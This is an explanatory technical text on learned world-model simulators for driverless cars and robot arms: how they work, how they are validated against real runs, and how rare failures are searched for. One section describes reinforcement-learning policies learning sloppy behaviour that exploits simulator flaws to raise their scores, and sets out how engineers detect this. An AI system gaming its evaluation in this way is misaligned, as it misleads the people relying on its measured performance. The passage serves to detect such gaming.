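A world model can generate pictures of places and events that no camera recorded. Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, describe one that runs inside AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator. AlpaSim runs the policy, the traffic, the physics and the camera renderer as separate programs, and by default its renderer is NuRec, which reconstructs scenes from recordings. The team replaced NuRec with OmniDreams, a video model with 2 billion parameters that they trained on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. One round works like this:

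1. The policy returns a path for the next few seconds.
2. AlpaSim plots the car's movement along it and the movements of everyone else.
3. For each camera, the software draws a plain sketch of the scene, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and people.
4. OmniDreams turns the sketch into realistic pictures, using its own recent pictures and a text prompt that sets the weather and time of day.
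5. The policy receives the pictures and plans again.

The system is a hybrid in which AlpaSim's ordinary software tracks where everything is and the OmniDreams network generates how it looks. OmniDreams draws mainly on its last 24 to 32 frames, about one second of video. If a lorry hides a cyclist for three seconds, a model that stored only recent frames could lose her. AlpaSim still has her position, so she can reappear in the right place, though her clothes may look different.

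On one NVIDIA GB300 chip, OmniDreams generates 68 frames a second for one camera, more than twice as fast as real time. With four cameras, it generates only 12 frames a second on one chip and 105 on 16 chips. At 12 frames a second, one chip takes about 2.4 hours to generate an hour of driving. At an average of 30 miles an hour, generating just the images for the 272 million death-free miles needed to match the human death rate would take about 22 million chip-hours, or 2,500 chips running for a year. Basant and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction needs much less computing. World models are therefore better for scenes that reconstruction can't produce than for simulating large numbers of ordinary miles.

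OmniDreams also generates video in batches. With four cameras, each batch is 16 frames, or 533 milliseconds of video, and AlpaSim has to fix everyone's path before requesting it. If a child steps out in one of those frames, the policy can't respond until the next batch. At 15 metres a second, that can add up to 8 metres to the stopping distance, so a collision in the simulator may result from this delay rather than from the policy.

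A world model trained only on real frames has not been trained to continue from its own slightly flawed ones, so its errors build up much as they do in a policy that learned by imitation. The remedy, *self forcing*, resembles DAgger in that the model trains on sequences it has generated itself. Basant and colleagues measured the remaining drift with the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real video and is lower when they are more similar. Over a 20-second run, the distance rose from 109 in the first five seconds to 409 in the last five. After further training with a model that had learned from longer clips, it rose from 96 to 268. The pictures still get noticeably less realistic within 20 seconds, although the team reports that they look decent after several minutes.

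The team also ran four policies through 501 scenes, once with each renderer. Both renderers ranked the policies in the same order by total collisions and departures from the road, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But this test compared one simulator with another rather than with real driving, and it counted only incidents within 4 metres of the recorded path, where reconstruction works best. Further from the path, NuRec's images got worse quickly, while OmniDreams' images degraded much less.

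Neither renderer corrects how the other vehicles behave. In a related test with NuRec, the Alpamayo 1.5 policy had a collision in 6.9% of scenes, including collisions at the rear of its car in 5.3% of scenes. AlpaSim can replay other drivers' recorded paths, so some of these rear collisions may be false crashes caused by the policy driving more slowly than the human did.

Engineers can also combine the two methods. One version of OmniDreams is trained to start from a flawed NuRec picture instead of random noise and remove the blur and ghosting. This keeps the layout of the real street, but the network fills in anything the cameras never recorded, such as what stands behind a parked van, with made-up detail.

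Adding an unusual object, such as an animal, to the first picture spoiled the video because the sketch had no matching box. The team solved this by training another version with some boxes removed at random, so that it learned to keep objects moving without them. The animal then moves plausibly through the video, but AlpaSim can't register a collision with it unless engineers also add it to the simulator's state.

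Waymo's simulators generate lidar data as well as camera images. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. A run can follow a real event and then switch to generated data, for example to test how the car evades someone driving the wrong way. In a simulator Waymo described earlier, a text prompt sets the weather, and the system generates both camera and lidar data from the same compact list of objects, which should help place a pedestrian in the same spot in both. To simulate hundreds of millions of miles, Waymo distils its large simulator models into ones that need less computing power, as it does for the policy. These descriptions don't establish how accurate the simulated data is, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark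 results or independent evaluation.

### Why safe driving makes a poor crash simulator

Careful drivers respond predictably to what is in front of them. When the brake lights ahead come on, they brake, and the gap stays open. A video model can predict recordings of such driving well while making little use of the action it receives, because the brake lights alone are enough to predict that the gap will stay open. If a policy then fails to brake, the model may still generate an open gap, which hides the crash that the test was meant to find.

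More of the same data does little to help. *X-World* (2026), by a team at the Chinese carmaker XPeng, classifies its training clips by how the car speeds up and slows down. Normal driving makes up 74.8% of the clips and standing still 21.0%, leaving 4.2% for everything else, including hard acceleration.

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) added the missing actions from CARLA, a hand-built simulator. It combined 88,000 CARLA clips, about half of them hazardous, with 4 million clips of ordinary driving video and 85,000 clips that have precise records of the car's path. In the hazardous clips, a competent driving program controls the car for one second. Another program then takes over for four seconds and makes the car turn off course, force its way into another lane, or accelerate at full throttle towards the vehicle ahead with the brakes disabled.

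For half the real clips with recorded paths, the team hid the path during training, so that the model also learned to predict what a normal driver would do. They never hid it for the CARLA clips, because the earlier pictures don't show that a car is about to swerve off the road, and a model that had to guess the path might start to treat swerving as normal.

The team gave the model real paths from recordings it had not trained on and measured how far the motion in the generated video differed from them. The average error was 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them. Real video scores 0.58 on the same measure because the network that estimates the car's motion makes errors. The clips therefore removed about half of the avoidable error, even though the CARLA simulator looks quite different from a real street.

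That test used safe paths. For dangerous ones there is no real video to compare with, so the team asked 15 people to choose between videos from three models. ReSim got the most votes both for realism and for following the path. People can judge whether a car appears to leave the road when it should, but not whether it skids the right distance. The model learned about collisions largely from CARLA, so its videos can repeat errors in CARLA's physics while looking much more convincing than CARLA's own.

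ReSim can also help choose between policies. On 300 difficult scenes where one of two policies failed and the other succeeded, each policy alone scored about 47 out of 100. ReSim then generated a video of each policy's plan, and another network scored the videos. Picking the plan with the higher-scoring video raised the score to 74.1, or 69.7 without the CARLA clips. Simply averaging the two plans scored 66.8, though, and a perfect choice would have scored 94.2.

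The model is also slow. Four seconds of video from one front camera takes two minutes on a single chip, 30 times slower than real time. For now, it is better suited to examining a few dangerous moments than to running long tests.

### What a learned simulator leaves out

A simulator that has learned to predict the next frame can drift away from reality as it builds on its own output. If a robot uses the simulator to plan one second ahead, acts and then starts again from a new picture, the errors have only a second to grow. But in a 20-second test at 30 frames a second, the simulator starts from one real picture and builds the next 600 on its own output, which is why the distance from real video grew so much in the OmniDreams test.

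The current frame is also an incomplete record of the scene. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines a video as a "partial, lossy" view of a hidden state. A model that starts from a picture of a parked van has to infer what is behind the van, and can be wrong from the first step.

Critics of learned simulators add that these models predict only the kinds of sensor readings recorded in their training data. If the data included no Geiger counter readings, the simulator won't predict any, however dangerous the plan is. The network may have learned something about radiation from its effects on the camera footage, but nobody can read that off the generated video. And if a robot's plan begins by covering the cameras with buckets, the simulator can correctly predict that the cameras will show the inside of a bucket, without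 showing what happens next.

Both objections apply to ordinary machines. The text prompt in OmniDreams can cover a road with snow, but the car's motion comes from AlpaSim's physics. Unless engineers also reduce the grip in AlpaSim, a simulated car travelling at 15 metres a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 19 metres, when a real car on snow might need 56. If a shirt falls over a robot's wrist camera, the camera can't show whether the gripper is tearing the cloth.

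Engineers can partly make up for what video leaves out by recording other measurements with it, such as wheel slip or gripping force, so that the model learns to predict them too. They can also score a test from the simulator's state instead of its images. For example, AlpaSim tracks the car's position even when every camera is dark, so it can still count a collision, which a simulator that outputs only video can't do.

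Supporters of learned simulators propose another remedy, which is to have the simulator output its confidence and to train less on predictions it is unsure of. If a rollout would normally change the policy's parameters $\theta$ by $\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the change becomes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, c\, g$$

with a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. At $c = 0.1$, a doubtful rollout has a tenth of the usual effect.

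This would reduce the harm from errors that the simulator can detect, but a network can also be confidently wrong, and reinforcement learning tends to lead the policy into the situations where it is. Suppose 10 situations in 1,000 have a flaw that makes a dangerous manoeuvre look rewarding, and the network's confidence is low in nine of them. The tenth still counts in full, so the policy will enter that situation more and more often as training goes on, and that one flaw can shape its behaviour.

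A confidence output doesn't help with missing measurements either. The simulator can predict every pixel correctly and with high confidence even when the radiation isn't recorded. Confidence is also likely to be lowest in rare and dangerous scenes, so scaling down the training there gives the policy the least practice in the scenes where practice matters most.

A low confidence score is more useful as a signal to stop the rollout and get better data, by running the same scene in a physics engine, staging it on a test track or recording more examples. XPeng's team already collects more clips of a manoeuvre, such as hard acceleration, when X-World does badly on it.

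## Checking the simulator against the real world

A simulator can give a wrong result with high confidence, and realistic images don't guarantee that it is accurate. A generated video may look perfect but show a cup staying in the gripper when it should have slipped. Engineers have to compare the simulator's results with real runs to find such errors.

### Matched runs

The basic experiment runs the same policy from the same starting situation in the simulator and in the real world.

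1. Choose the policies, the tasks and the rule for success before seeing any results.
2. For each real run, record the camera images, the positions of the objects, the joint angles and the instruction at the start, and set up the simulator to match.
3. Run every policy from every starting situation in both, more than once if the outcome varies.
4. Score all the runs by the same rule, and compare individual pairs of runs as well as success rates.
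5. Correct the simulator where the results differ, then repeat the experiment with policies and situations that played no part in the correction.

Step 5 matters because a simulator has many adjustable settings. If engineers change the friction, the motor delay and the weight of the cup until four policies succeed as often in simulation as in the real world, they have shown only that three settings can fit four numbers. A fifth policy may grip the cup by its rim, and whether that policy succeeds may depend on how far the rim bends, which nobody has checked.

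Comparing only success and failure can also be too coarse. Suppose a simulated car stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian and the real car stops 20 centimetres short. Both runs count as "no collision", but at a slightly higher speed only the real car would hit her. Engineers therefore also compare distances, speeds and forces.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose engineers test $K$ policies, and policy $i$ has a success rate of $s_i$ in the real world and $\hat{s}_i$ in the simulator. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line:

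$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(\hat{s}_i-\bar{\hat{s}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{s}_i-\bar{\hat{s}})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over the policies. The correlation is 1 if the pairs lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The *average error in success rate* measures how far the simulated rates are from the real ones:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i |\hat{s}_i - s_i|$$

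The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures how much the simulator's ranking mistakes matter. For each policy, it takes the worst mistake involving that policy, weighted by the real difference between the two policies, and then averages over all of them:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \max_{j \ne i}\; |s_i - s_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(\hat{s}_i > \hat{s}_j) \ne (s_i > s_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator puts the two policies in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. Swapping policies with real rates of 79% and 80% adds little to the total, while swapping policies with real rates of 20% and 80% adds a lot.

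A simulator can have a perfect correlation and still be badly wrong:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Simulated success rate | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Error in points | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Each simulated rate is 40 points plus half the real rate, so $r = 1$. The simulated rates also rank the policies correctly, so the MMRV is 0. But the average error is 15 points, and the worst policy's simulated rate is 30 points too high. A developer who accepted any policy that succeeded at least half the time in simulation would accept one that fails four times out of five in the real world.

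If engineers know the line, they can use it to correct the simulated rate. A new policy that scores 65% in this simulator should have a real rate of $2 \times (65 - 40) = 50\%$. But the correction doubles any random error in the simulated rate, and it works only if the new policy falls on the same line as the old ones.

A low average error can also mislead. If three policies have real rates of 48, 50 and 52% and the simulator returns 50% for all of them, the average error is only 1.3 points, but the simulator cannot show which policy is best.

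### Four experiments with robot arms

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model on DROID, a public collection of robot-arm recordings, and ran it from the first images of runs in RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks policies by their results on real arms. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used RoboArena runs to test a world model called HF-WM. Wang and colleagues compared their Interactive World Simulator, which has a separate model for each task, with a real two-armed robot. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its world model with RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional physics simulator, so its policy results measure agreement between two simulators and can't reveal errors that both share.

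| World model | Policies and runs | Source of the actions | Scoring of the simulated runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld | 8 policies, 4,186 runs | Policy reacting to generated pictures | GPT-4o, from 0 to 5 | $r = 0.989$ |
| HF-WM | 6 policies, 90 runs each | Replay of each real run | GPT-5, success or failure | $r = 0.983$, average error 2.41 points, MMRV 0.002 |
| Interactive World Simulator | 4 types of policy at several stages of training, 20 starts in each of 4 tasks | Policy reacting to generated pictures | Task scores, such as clips threaded with a rope | Strong correlation, scores slightly too high in 3 tasks |
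| DreamTrue | 4 policies, 60 runs each | Replay of each RoboTwin run | People, success or failure | $r = 0.964$, average error 7.08 points |

Replaying recorded actions in a world model tests only whether the model predicts their outcomes correctly. The actions come from a run that has already happened, so replay can't replace the original test. It also leaves out the errors that arise when a flaw in a generated picture makes a policy act differently. RoboWorld and the Interactive World Simulator include these errors because their policies act on generated pictures throughout.

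HF-WM has the best numbers for success rates. Its average error amounts to a net difference of 13 successes over 540 runs. Its small MMRV comes from a single pair of policies whose simulated success rates were equal but whose real results differed by one success in 90.

Most recordings of robots show successful attempts, so a world model can learn that objects rise whenever the gripper does, and overrate policies as a result. Li and colleagues measured this effect in an earlier world model, Ctrl-World. Of 144 failures recorded in RoboTwin, Ctrl-World's videos showed 26 (18%) as successes, while DreamTrue's showed 12 (8%). The average error was 12.92 points with Ctrl-World and 7.08 with DreamTrue.

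To get this improvement, the team changed where the gripper ended up in recorded movements, so that some grasps would miss. No real video of the altered movements existed, so the team trained a separate network on 31,600 videos, most of which were generated videos that people had checked for defects, and used its scores to train the world model. In another test with altered movements, human raters found faulty interactions, such as an object rising with a gripper that had missed it, in 48% of the videos before this training and 6% after it. Tu and colleagues used a similar method for HF-WM. In one video HF-WM generated before the training, a cup hung in the air after the gripper had let go.

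Even DreamTrue's success rates look more accurate than its individual predictions. Its overall success rate was 0.4 points too high, but 23 of its 240 outcomes were wrong. It predicted success for 12 runs that failed and failure for 11 that succeeded, so the errors nearly cancelled out. This cancelling also makes its average error hard to compare with HF-WM's. DreamTrue's average covers 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting with ten runs each, so one wrong outcome can move a rate by 10 points, compared with 1.1 points for HF-WM, where each rate covers 90 outcomes.

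Wang and colleagues argue that slightly overrating policies doesn't make their simulator less useful, because a policy that does much better in it will probably do better in reality too. That is a good argument for using the simulator to choose between policies, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether the best one is good enough. The test was also fairly easy, because its 20 starting positions per task came from the same range as the simulator's training data.

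To move further from the training data, Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images to look like mines, spacecraft and operating rooms. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena's leaderboard. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, and nobody ran the robots in a mine. A simulator that ignored the surroundings could get the same result, so the correlation is weak evidence that this simulator can predict how a policy would perform in such unfamiliar settings.

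### Errors from the judge

RoboWorld uses GPT-4o to judge whether a simulated run succeeded. GPT-4o receives one picture for each second of a 30-second run and scores the two halves separately. The run gets the higher of the two scores, so it can still get full marks if the robot puts a cup on a shelf in the first half and knocks it off in the second.

The scale gives partial credit because the world model sometimes fails before the policy does. Objects in its videos can fall apart when the gripper touches them. A run that fails this way gets 3 out of 5. This avoids penalizing the policy for the simulator's error, but it may also reward a policy that was about to drop the object.

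Jeon and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on about 100 runs and found that GPT-4o's were about one point higher on average. GPT-4o sometimes reported a success when nothing in the scene had moved. Adding one point to every score wouldn't change the correlation, as in the four-policy example. These scores also can't give an average error in success rate, because they measure progress on a scale of 0 to 5.

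The correlation also depends on the choice of judge and scale:

| Judge | Progress score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.989 | 0.901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 | 0.876 |

The published headline figure is the highest of the four. The success rates are closer to what a buyer of the robot would want to know, but they correlate noticeably less with the leaderboard.

A simple formula shows how a judge's errors affect a success rate. If the judge accepts a fraction $a$ of the successes and a fraction $b$ of the failures, a policy with a success rate of $s$ in the videos gets a measured rate of

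$$q = as + b(1-s)$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.10$, the judge overrates a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, scoring it at 27%, and slightly underrates one that succeeds 80% of the time, scoring it at 78%. Engineers can estimate $a$ and $b$ by asking people to score a sample of the videos, then calculate the true success rate $s$ from the judge's score $q$ using $s = (q-b)/(a-b)$.

Errors in the judge and the world model can also offset each other. If objects in the generated videos fall apart too often, the policies fail too often, and a lenient judge can bring their scores back up to about the right level. In the HF-WM experiment, GPT-5 judged the generated videos while people judged the real runs, so the error of 2.41 points combines both sources. Running GPT-5 on videos of the real runs would help separate them, because any disagreement with the human labels there would come from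 the judge.

For DreamTrue, several people scored each video without knowing which world model or policy had produced it, and the majority decided the score. Human scoring avoids most of an automatic judge's errors, but just watching 4,186 half-minute videos would take one person about 35 hours.

### What a high correlation doesn't establish

Six or eight policies are a small sample. The standard formula for a confidence interval treats the policies as a random sample. It gives a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.998 for HF-WM's correlation of 0.983, and 0.54 to 0.98 for RoboWorld's correlation of 0.901 for success rates. Running each policy more times makes its measured rate more precise, but finding out whether the relationship holds for a new design requires testing more policies.

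The correlation also depends on how different the policies are. If their real success rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$ and the simulator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, the correlation is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

For a mixture of good and bad policies with $\sigma_s = 25$ points and $\sigma_e = 5$, this gives a correlation of 0.98. Successive versions of one policy may differ much less, and with $\sigma_s = 2$ and the same simulator, the correlation is 0.37. A simulator that ranks the policies on a public leaderboard almost perfectly may therefore be little help in deciding whether this week's version of a policy is better than last week's.

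Rare failures are even harder to measure. Suppose a policy fails once in 1,000 runs and a world model has the same error rates as DreamTrue. In 10,000 simulated runs, the videos should show about nine of the 10 expected failures, but they would also show roughly 1,145 of the 9,990 successes (about 11.5%) as failures. The simulated failure rate would be more than 100 times too high, and the nine correctly predicted failures would be hard to find among the false ones. Confirming the rate with matched runs would take thousands of real trials, so none of these experiments supports a claim about failures that rare.

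### Policies that exploit the simulator's errors

A simulator can be accurate for the policies that engineers used to check it but wrong for a policy trained in it, because reinforcement learning steers the policy towards behaviour that exploits the simulator's flaws. For example, if a simulated cup rises even when the fingers close just beside it, the policy may learn a quicker, sloppier movement that works only in the simulator. Choosing among policies by their simulated scores has a milder form of the same effect, because the simulator often overrates the policy with the best score.

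The four experiments provide little evidence about this danger, because none of them used reinforcement learning inside the world model and then checked the result on a real robot. Wang and colleagues instead trained policies on 100 demonstrations that people had recorded by steering a simulated arm. Across five tasks, one of them in a conventional physics simulator, one type of policy scored 87.9% after this training and 90.3% after training on real demonstrations. Another, π0.5, scored 73.1% and 88.8%. The simulated data was clearly useful, but a person demonstrating a task normally tries to do it properly and isn't searching for flaws in the simulator that raise a score.

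HF-WM comes a little closer to a test. At each step, π0.5 proposed four possible chunks of actions, HF-WM generated a video of each, and another network chose the chunk with the best predicted outcome. This raised the success rate on 90 simulated tasks from 27.8% to 30.0%. The world model's errors didn't cancel the benefit of choosing, but there were only four proposals to choose from, and the policy that made them hadn't been trained to exploit those errors.

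To detect exploitation, engineers can save versions of the policy during training and test each one in both the simulator and the real world. Suppose they run each version 50 times on the real robot and get these results:

| Stage of training | Simulated success | Real success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Middle | 75% | 66% | 9 |
| Late | 90% | 58% | 32 |

The fall in real success from 66% to 58% could easily be chance with so few runs. The gap between simulated and real success is more informative because it grows by 26 points between the early and late stages, which is 2.6 standard errors if the simulated rates are exact. The late version has probably learned something that works only in the simulator.

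Engineers next need to find out what the late version has learned. They can list the starting situations in which the early version failed in simulation and the late one succeeded, and run those on the real robot first. If the cup stays on the table in most of them, the recordings should show which movement the simulator is rewarding by mistake. An easier first check is to replay the same actions in a second simulator that was built differently, though the two may share a flaw. Engineers can also slightly change the friction or the camera angle in the simulator. A trick that relies on an exact error will often stop working, but so will a genuine skill that is fragile, so only the real runs can show which of the two the robot has learned.

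After correcting a fault in the simulator, developers can run the actions from known real failures through it and count how many it still shows as successes. They then have to continue training and measure the gap between simulated and real performance again, because further training may lead the policy to exploit a different error.

### Comparing simulation with a test track

Driverless cars need the same checks, but staging a near-crash requires a closed track and a dummy. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Daniel Fremont and colleagues used software to search a simulator for situations where a driverless car came dangerously close to a pedestrian. They then staged some of the safe and unsafe cases with a real car on a test track in California. The track result matched the simulation in 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of those that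 were safe in simulation.

The simulator was a good guide to which cases were worth testing on the track, and its false alarms led to little more than some wasted runs. Missed dangers are more serious, and about one in 15 of the tests that looked safe in simulation were unsafe with a real car. The team deliberately chose difficult situations, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary driving, but it is far too high for a simulated pass to count as proof of safety in such situations.

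Even a perfectly accurate simulator can't reliably rank two policies when the tests are so easy that both pass almost all of them, as comma.ai's two simulator-trained policies did.

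## Choosing test scenarios and searching for rare failures

A test can reveal a failure only if it includes the situation that causes it. Engineers turn the operating domain into tests in four steps:

1. List the conditions in the domain, such as road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.
2. Write abstract scenarios, which describe a situation in words without numbers.
3. Choose the parameters that can vary in each scenario, and their values.
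4. Set the criteria for a pass before running anything.

Suppose a company wants its cars to drive on city roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. Roadworks are common there, so one abstract scenario might be that a row of cones closes the car's lane at night and the car has to merge into the lane on its left. Ten parameters describe this scenario fairly well.

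| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed at the start | 8, 11, 14, 17 or 20 m/s | 5 |
| Distance at which the first cone comes into view | 30, 50, 70, 100 or 150 m | 5 |
| Length of the slanting row that closes the lane | 15, 30, 45 or 60 m | 4 |
| Space between cones | 2, 4, 8 or 12 m | 4 |
| Cones missing or lying on their sides | 0, 1 or 3 | 3 |
| Lighting | Street lamps, none, or a work lamp facing the traffic | 3 |
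| Road surface | Dry or wet | 2 |
| Gap to the car behind in the left lane | 10, 20, 30, 45 or 60 m | 5 |
| Speed of that car | 5 m/s slower, equal, or 5 m/s faster | 3 |
| Road worker | Absent, behind the cones, or stepping out | 3 |

$$5 \times 5 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 \times 3 \times 3 = 324{,}000$$

At 20 seconds a run, all the combinations add up to 1,800 hours of driving, and this is only one scenario.

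Some combinations of test conditions have no safe outcome. On a wet road, a car travelling at 20 metres a second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. If the first cone comes into view at 30 metres and there is no room to merge, the car will hit the cones whatever the policy does. The policy may still be at fault in a real case, because a careful driver slows down before a bend that could hide something. Engineers should therefore start the run further back and let the policy control the speed.

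The basic pass criteria are that the car touches nothing and stays out of the closed area. A car that stopped at the first cone and stayed there would meet both, so the test also needs a time limit for getting past when traffic leaves a usable gap. The test should also limit how hard the car behind has to brake. If that car is 10 metres back and 5 metres per second faster, and its driver takes a second to react, it has to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared to avoid a collision. This merge would pass with a limit of 3 but fail with a limit of 2, so engineers should set the limit before they see any results.

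The same steps work for a robot arm that puts cups on a shelf. The scenario parameters might include the cup's position, weight and wetness, and whether someone reaches into the arm's space.

### Why open-loop scores can mislead

Engineers could test the cone scenario with much less effort in open loop, using a recording of a person driving past the cones. Suppose the person moved 3.5 metres to the left, and the score is the average distance between the recorded path and the policy's path over 8 seconds. Policy A makes the same move one second later, still well before the cones, and its average error is $3.5 \times 1 \div 8 = 0.44$ metres. Policy B matches the person's timing but drives 30 centimetres too far to the right, which is enough to clip the cones. Its average error is 0.30 metres, so it scores better than Policy A.

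*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems that have scores on both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The closed-loop scores come from routes in the CARLA simulator.

| System | Open-loop error (lower is better) | Closed-loop driving score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.8 |
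| VAD | 0.91 | 39.4 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.9 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.9 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.6 |

UniAD has the lowest error and the second-worst driving score. If lower error always went with better driving, the correlation between the two rankings would be −1. The paper reports −0.36, but the numbers in its table give −0.14. With seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

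A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, does much better. It checks whether the planned path would hit anything or leave the road, and how much progress it would make, rather than measuring its distance from a recording. Its ranking of eight systems had a correlation of 0.90 with their closed-loop ranking on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came fifth in closed loop. The paper attributes this to penalties for slow driving, but it also describes the scoring rules behind these results as counting speed separately, so the cause is unclear.

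These systems differ in many ways besides their scores. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by retraining one planner, PlanTF, in 12 runs and scoring each version in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Six of the 12 versions had lower open-loop error than the original, but all 12 scored worse in closed-loop simulation. In one run, the average open-loop error fell from 3.56 to 3.37 metres while the closed-loop score fell from 0.53 to 0.36. A developer who relied on open-loop error would therefore have released six versions with worse closed-loop scores than the original. The closed-loop score covers only 56 scenarios, so some of the individual drops could be chance.

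### Three ways to look for failures

Closed-loop testing still leaves the choice of which combinations to run. The most direct method is to *sample from recorded frequencies*. Engineers count how often each condition occurs in their fleet's recordings and draw test runs at the same rates. Let $x$ be one complete set of parameters, $p(x)$ its recorded frequency, and $f(x)$ a function that is 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

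$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x)$$

In $N$ runs, engineers should expect $NP$ failures, with a typical random variation of $\sqrt{NP}$. The relative error is therefore $1/\sqrt{NP}$. For a one-in-a-million failure and a relative error of 10%,

$$N = \frac{1}{0.1^2 \times 10^{-6}} = 100 \text{ million}$$

At 20 seconds each, these runs add up to 63 years of driving.

A *search* needs far fewer runs. The program measures how close each run came to failure, for instance by the smallest distance between the car and anything else, and changes the parameters to bring the next run closer. If the car clears the vehicle behind by 2 metres when the gap is 45 metres and by 1 metre when it is 30, the program tries 20 next. Fremont and colleagues used a similar search to find the dangerous cases they staged on a test track. A search works less well when a failure isn't preceded by near misses. If the policy fails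 only when a cone lies on its side, gradually changing the gap won't lead the program to that failure. The results also don't show how often a failure would happen on the road, because the program chose parameters that were dangerous, whether or not they were common.

*Importance sampling* can estimate the failure rate as well. Engineers draw the runs from a new distribution $q(x)$, in which dangerous situations are more common than in $p(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

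$$P = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[w(x)\,f(x)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

To estimate $P$, engineers add up the weights $w$ of the runs that failed and divide by the total number of runs. If the tests include a situation 10,000 times as often as real traffic does, each failure in that situation counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a worker steps out from the cones in one pass out of 10,000, and the policy hits the worker in one of every 100 such passes. The failure rate is one in a million. If engineers make the worker step out in every run, the policy fails in one run out of 100, and every failure has the same weight of 0.0001. With equal weights, the relative error depends only on the number of failures in the tests, so if $Q$ is the failure rate under $q$,

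$$N \approx \frac{1}{0.1^2 \times Q} = \frac{1}{0.1^2 \times 0.01} = 10{,}000$$

This is one ten-thousandth of the 100 million runs that plain sampling needs.

The gain shrinks quickly if the weights are unequal. Suppose 99 failures have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.01. That one failure then makes up half the estimate. The 100 failures are worth only as much as

$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{0.0199^2}{0.000101} \approx 4$$

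equally weighted ones, and the relative error is about 50% instead of 10%. Getting back to 10% would take about 25 times as many runs.

Missing a type of failure is worse. In the example, the worker steps out in every run, so the tests can't show whether the policy also fails once in a million passes without a worker, perhaps because of a fallen cone. If it does, the true failure rate is two in a million, but engineers would still get an estimate of one in a million, with an apparent error of only 10% and no sign in the results that anything was missed.

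The engineers could guard against this by leaving the worker out of half the runs. But in 20,000 runs, the 10,000 without a worker have only a 1% chance of including the second failure. If it appears, its weight is about 2, and the estimated failure rate is roughly 50 times the true one. Importance sampling is efficient only for failures that engineers already know roughly where to find.

### A claimed speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times

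Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used a neural network to search for rare failures. Their *Nature* paper is the source of the claim that tests can run 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without bias. The network controls the vehicles around the car under test. They usually drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability that the network has learned. The software records that probability, so it can calculate each crash's weight.

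Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because very few moments in traffic affect whether a crash follows. The team used a separate measure of danger to identify uncritical moments, removed them, and trained on the rest. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

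The paper's most detailed example is a 400-metre drive on a simulated two-lane highway. Plain sampling needed 190 million tests to reach the team's chosen precision, while the new method needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The new method raised the crash rate from 0.000000158 to 0.00321 per test, a factor of about 20,000. With equal weights, the number of tests would have fallen by about the same factor, so the unequal weights seem to have made the reduction ten times smaller.

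"Without bias" means that the method gives the same crash rate, on average, as plain sampling in the same simulated traffic. It doesn't remove the simulator's errors, and if the simulated traffic never includes a fallen cone, neither method will detect that a policy fails because of one. The team also tested a real car on two test tracks in Michigan, surrounding it with virtual traffic. These tests avoid some errors in simulating the car but still rely on a model of other drivers.

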